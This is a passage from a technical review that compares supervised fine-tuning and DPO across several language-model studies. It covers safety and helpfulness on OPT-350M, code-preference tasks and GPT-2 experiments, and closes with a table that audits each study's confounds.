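| SFT, then DPO | 44% | 66% | 55% |

According to the abstract, the combined model ranks first on all metrics, but SFT alone has the highest harmlessness rate. The combined model compares even less favourably on average reward, scoring −3.68 on the harmful prompts, slightly worse than the base model's −3.60.

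If the answers are independent, SFT's 11-point lead over DPO has a standard error of about 7 points, and the standard error is similar for the combined model's 3-point lead over SFT. Pairing the answers by prompt would probably reduce both errors, but the paper reports only totals. The leads are also in doubt because the researchers chose the cut-offs, −3 for harmlessness and −2 for helpfulness, after inspecting sample outputs, and many scores lie close to them.

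Training favoured SFT, which ran for two epochs, while DPO ran for one and updated only LoRA weights because of limited memory. The paper acknowledges both constraints and suggests they may explain DPO's lower score. The LoRA penalty is hard to estimate without the learning rates, but it can easily exceed the effect of the loss function. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 1.6 to 2.2 points, while adding DPO after SFT gained at most 0.8.

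The paper also cites noisy labels as a cause, since many pairs contain two equally harmful responses. Both arms used the same pairs, so this is not a confound, but it harms the two losses differently. If the labels on such pairs are arbitrary, their DPO updates push in opposite directions and largely cancel. With SFT, the model still learns from every chosen response what an answer to a question looks like. This mattered a lot for OPT-350M, because the base model often gave empty or irrelevant replies.

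DPO's low score is therefore partly the cold-start problem that Raghavendra and colleagues found when they ran DPO without SFT. Preference pairs train the model to favour the better of two sensible replies, which is of limited use if the model rarely produces a sensible reply. A fair second attempt would train both arms for two epochs with the same kind of fine-tuning and test them on several hundred prompts. SFT might well still win from this starting point, but the result would be weak evidence about models that can already hold a conversation.

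### Code preferences and the third response

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* argues that the choice of training method should depend on the task. According to the paper, SFT is enough when someone can verify that a solution is the best possible, as with correctness, security and code smells (signs of poor structure). It recommends SFT followed by DPO when a better solution may exist that nobody has found, as with efficiency, complexity and conciseness.

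The theoretical argument relies on the three-response example from the discussion of chosen-only SFT, in which the dataset records only that A is better than B.

| | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | C (not in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| SFT with zero loss | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DPO with zero loss, one possibility | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

If A is correct code and C is not, DPO has made the model worse, because the probability of A fell from 0.3 to 0.2. But if C is a faster program than A, DPO has led to a solution that imitation would not have produced, and the paper's term for this is exploration.

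The example shows where the DPO loss allows the model to end up, which is not necessarily where training takes it. Suppose each response has its own adjustable score. The DPO gradient then raises A's score, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's alone. After a change of 1 in each direction, the probabilities are

$$\frac{(0.3\,e,\;0.2\,e^{-1},\;0.5)}{1.389}\approx(0.59,\;0.05,\;0.36).$$

A has become more likely relative to C, and its probability approaches 1 with more training. The outcome in the paper's example requires the responses to share weights, so that lowering the probability of B also lowers the probability of the similar response A.

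Real models behave this way. The study tracked 500 training examples and found that DPO lowered the average log-probability of every kind of response it measured, including the chosen ones, even after SFT. The probability moved to the output that was already most likely. Whether this helps depends on how good that output is, and the preference pair contains no information about that. Calling this "exploration" overstates what happens, because the model generates no new responses during DPO.

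### What the code experiments found

The training data for SFT and DPO match well. For each task, SFT trained on the chosen solutions from one set of pairs and DPO trained on the full pairs. Both started from the same six models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. The table below shows the main score for each task. For security, this is the share of secure answers. For the other tasks, it is the share of 500 problems on which at least one of five attempts passed every test and met the criterion.

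| Task | SFT's average lead over DPO alone | Models that improved when DPO followed SFT | Average change from adding DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 3.0 | 0 of 6 | −1.0 |
| Security | 12.2 | 3 of 6 | +0.2 |
| Code smells | 3.0 | 0 of 6 | −0.9 |
| Efficiency | 1.9 | 4 of 6 | −0.3 |
| Complexity | 5.8 | 1 of 6 | −1.0 |
| Conciseness | 2.5 | 4 of 6 | +0.4 |

SFT alone beat DPO alone in all 36 comparisons, so the better loss did not depend on the task. The paper's task-dependence concerns only the effect of adding DPO after SFT, and even that pattern is weak. Complexity belongs to the group in which DPO should help, but adding DPO lowered the score for five of the six models. The average changes are also small for a test of 500 problems, where a score near 20% has a standard error of 1.8 points.

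A different measure, the share of passing solutions that also meet the criterion, gives better evidence for the paper's hypothesis. On this measure, SFT followed by DPO beat SFT alone for all six models on conciseness and for five on efficiency. The study also compared the models on problems that all of them had solved, because a model could otherwise do well by solving only the easy problems, where short programs are common. The combined training most often gave the best solution there too. DPO after SFT probably makes working code shorter and somewhat faster, but it also seems to produce less working code, which is why the main scores barely move.

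A plausible reason is that, in the pairs for efficiency, complexity and conciseness, both solutions had passed all the tests, so DPO was lowering the probability of correct programs.

The combined training also took much longer than SFT alone, 344 minutes against 122 for correctness and 895 against 116 for code smells. No arm continued SFT for the same time, so some of the change in style could come from extra training. The training description gives a limit of five epochs but no learning rate or $\beta$, so tuning could still partly explain why SFT beat DPO in every comparison.

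Even so, the sweep is what we would expect from the earlier experiments. The solutions in the pool were written by human programmers and three code models of 32 to 34 billion parameters, then filtered by tests. They are mostly much better than what models of 1 to 7 billion parameters write themselves, so these smaller models can improve a lot by imitating them.

### A preference loss that is almost SFT

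*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* used the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The main task was to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. The chosen response was the correct label, and the rejected response was the wrong one.

| Training | Best accuracy on 40,430 development questions |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
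| SFT for 3 epochs, then DPO | 89.77% |
| SFT for 9 epochs, then DPO | 90.05% |

The study concludes that DPO adds little to strong SFT and can match it without any SFT first. It suggests that DPO alone did well because the preference signal resembles the supervised one. The resemblance is closer than that. The printed DPO loss has no reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log P_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log P_\theta(y_l\mid x)]\big).$$

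There are only two labels, and the model gives each a score, $z_w$ for the correct one and $z_l$ for the wrong one, before converting the scores to probabilities. The difference between the two log-probabilities is then simply $z_w-z_l$, and so

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta[z_w-z_l]\big)=-\log\frac{e^{\beta z_w}}{e^{\beta z_w}+e^{\beta z_l}}.$$

With $\beta=1$ this is exactly the SFT loss. With the study's value of 0.2, it is the SFT loss with both scores multiplied by 0.2, so the margins have to grow wider before the training updates shrink. If the code matches the printed formula, the near tie is unsurprising, because "DPO only" is SFT with one altered setting and "SFT, then DPO" is close to continued SFT at a lower learning rate.

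If a starting model gets one question wrong by a margin of 10 in its scores and another right by the same margin, the printed loss gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12. It therefore puts more weight on the mistake, as SFT does, whereas standard DPO starts with a weight of 0.5 for both.

(The OPT-350M paper also prints a DPO loss without a reference model. It trained with Hugging Face's library, which includes one by default, so that is more likely an omission in the text. The GPT-2 study extended its own training code, which makes the question harder to settle from the paper.)

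The 0.18-point gain from adding DPO amounts to about 73 questions, and the study calls such differences descriptive because each setting ran once. Its hyperparameter search gives a sense of the noise. DPO from the nine-epoch SFT checkpoint, with the same learning rate and $\beta$, scored 89.75% in the search, which is below SFT alone, and 90.05% in the final comparison. That 0.30-point gap is larger than the gain from adding DPO, though the two runs may have used different numbers of epochs.

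The second task, continuing Shakespeare's sonnets, is closer to ordinary language generation. The chosen response was Shakespeare's text, and the rejected one came from the model. The study kept only rejected continuations that scored between 60 and 90 on chrF, which measures overlap with the original, although the SFT model averages about 42 on new sonnets. If both figures use the same calculation, the rejected texts overlap with Shakespeare far more than the model's usual output does. DPO was therefore making close imitations less likely while the test rewarded them, which would work against DPO.

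Adding more rejected continuations per sonnet, which gave 325 pairs from 65 prompts, produced no gain. The study attributes this to overtraining on a narrow set of prompts, but the choice of rejected texts could also explain the result.

### Disagreements that matching removes

Some of the conflicts in this literature disappear once the comparisons are alike. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO beat SFT on Anthropic's dialogue data, whereas *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, which also used that data, reports that DPO lost. But Rafailov and colleagues started DPO from the SFT model, while the second paper's losing DPO run started from the base OPT-350M model. When DPO followed SFT on OPT-350M, it also did slightly better than SFT alone. The two studies made different comparisons, so their results don't conflict, but neither has a continued-SFT arm.

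The apparent conflict over whether DPO needs SFT first has a similar explanation. Raghavendra and colleagues found that DPO worked badly from a base model, while DPO on GPT-2 seemed to work without SFT. But the GPT-2 training used two labels and no reference model, which made it in effect SFT.

Sharma and colleagues resolved another disagreement by changing the SFT data. DPO gave a large gain over SFT when the SFT answers came from GPT-3.5, but most of that gain disappeared when GPT-4 also wrote the answers used for SFT.

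### Disagreements that remain

Which method wins depends most clearly on how good the chosen responses are compared with the model's own. SFT won every comparison in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, where the chosen solutions came from authors much stronger than the model. DPO won in Geng and colleagues' experiment with pairs from weaker models, and on Rafailov and colleagues' summaries, which were about as good as the model's own. In each case, both methods used the same pairs, so differences in data between them can't explain the opposite results.

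There is also evidence that the gap between SFT and DPO depends on the task. In Pang and colleagues' experiment, SFT led by 4.4 points on MATH, while DPO led by 3.0 on ARC-Challenge. The change of winner could be due to chance, but the gap shifted by 7.4 points between the two tests, which is about four standard errors from zero. The standard error accounts for chance variation in the test questions but not in the training runs.

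Dependence on scale is the least secure of the three. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* includes Qwen2.5-Coder at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the same two sizes between which Li found the reversal. With the same pairs at both sizes, SFT's lead over DPO shrank on four of the six tasks but never reversed. For DeepSeek-Coder, the lead grew on four of the six between 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, so the two model families show no clear trend. DPO may still work better for a larger model once its own responses are better than the chosen ones, but size would then matter only because the same data is worse relative to the model.

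The table applies the audit to these four studies and to the main comparisons from earlier sections.

| Study | Reported result | Main difference besides the loss | Method it favours | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | SFT ahead at 1.5B, DPO at 7B | Author of the responses; shared learning rate; LoRA at 7B | Probably DPO at 7B | A reversal between two recipes, cause unknown |
| *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* | SFT ahead | DPO had half the epochs and used LoRA | SFT | Very little; the lead could be chance |
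| *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* | SFT ahead; adding DPO helps on some tasks | Tuning not reported; extra stage in the combined arm | Unclear for DPO alone | SFT leads on strong chosen solutions |
| *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* | Near tie | DPO loss printed without a reference model | Neither; it makes the losses alike | Nothing firm about standard DPO |
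| Rafailov and colleagues, summaries | DPO ahead | Limited tuning of both | Unclear | DPO leads when the chosen responses resemble the model's own |
| Pang and colleagues | SFT ahead in mathematics, DPO in science | Little | Unclear | The gap depends on the task |
| Geng and colleagues, weak pairs | DPO ahead | Little | Unclear | DPO can gain where imitation does harm |
| Pan and colleagues | Near tie with strong chosen responses and fresh rejected ones | One learning rate per method | Unclear | Imitation captures most of the gain on AlpacaEval |
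| Tajwar and colleagues, realistic data | DPO ahead | 20 settings for DPO, 4 for SFT | DPO | A lead of uncertain size |
| Sharma and colleagues | DPO helps only with a weak teacher | Critic stronger than the teacher | DPO | The gain depends on who wrote the SFT data |
| Xiong and colleagues | SFT enough for simple search agents, DPO better for multi-step ones | Little within each design | Unclear | The gap depends on the agent and its data |
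| Raghavendra and colleagues | SFT best on small budgets, a mixture on larger ones | Different prompts and authors in most tasks | Varies | Advice on budgets, not on the loss |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, UltraFeedback | DPO after SFT far ahead | Extra stage; only DPO tuned | DPO | Probably a smaller lead |
| Spangher and colleagues | Tie on summaries, DPO ahead on dialogue | Little; similar searches | Unclear | Weak evidence that the gap depends on the task |
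| Aneesh and colleagues | Near tie from the same checkpoint | Different numbers of samples; small SFT term in DPO | Unclear | Near tie on self-generated answers |
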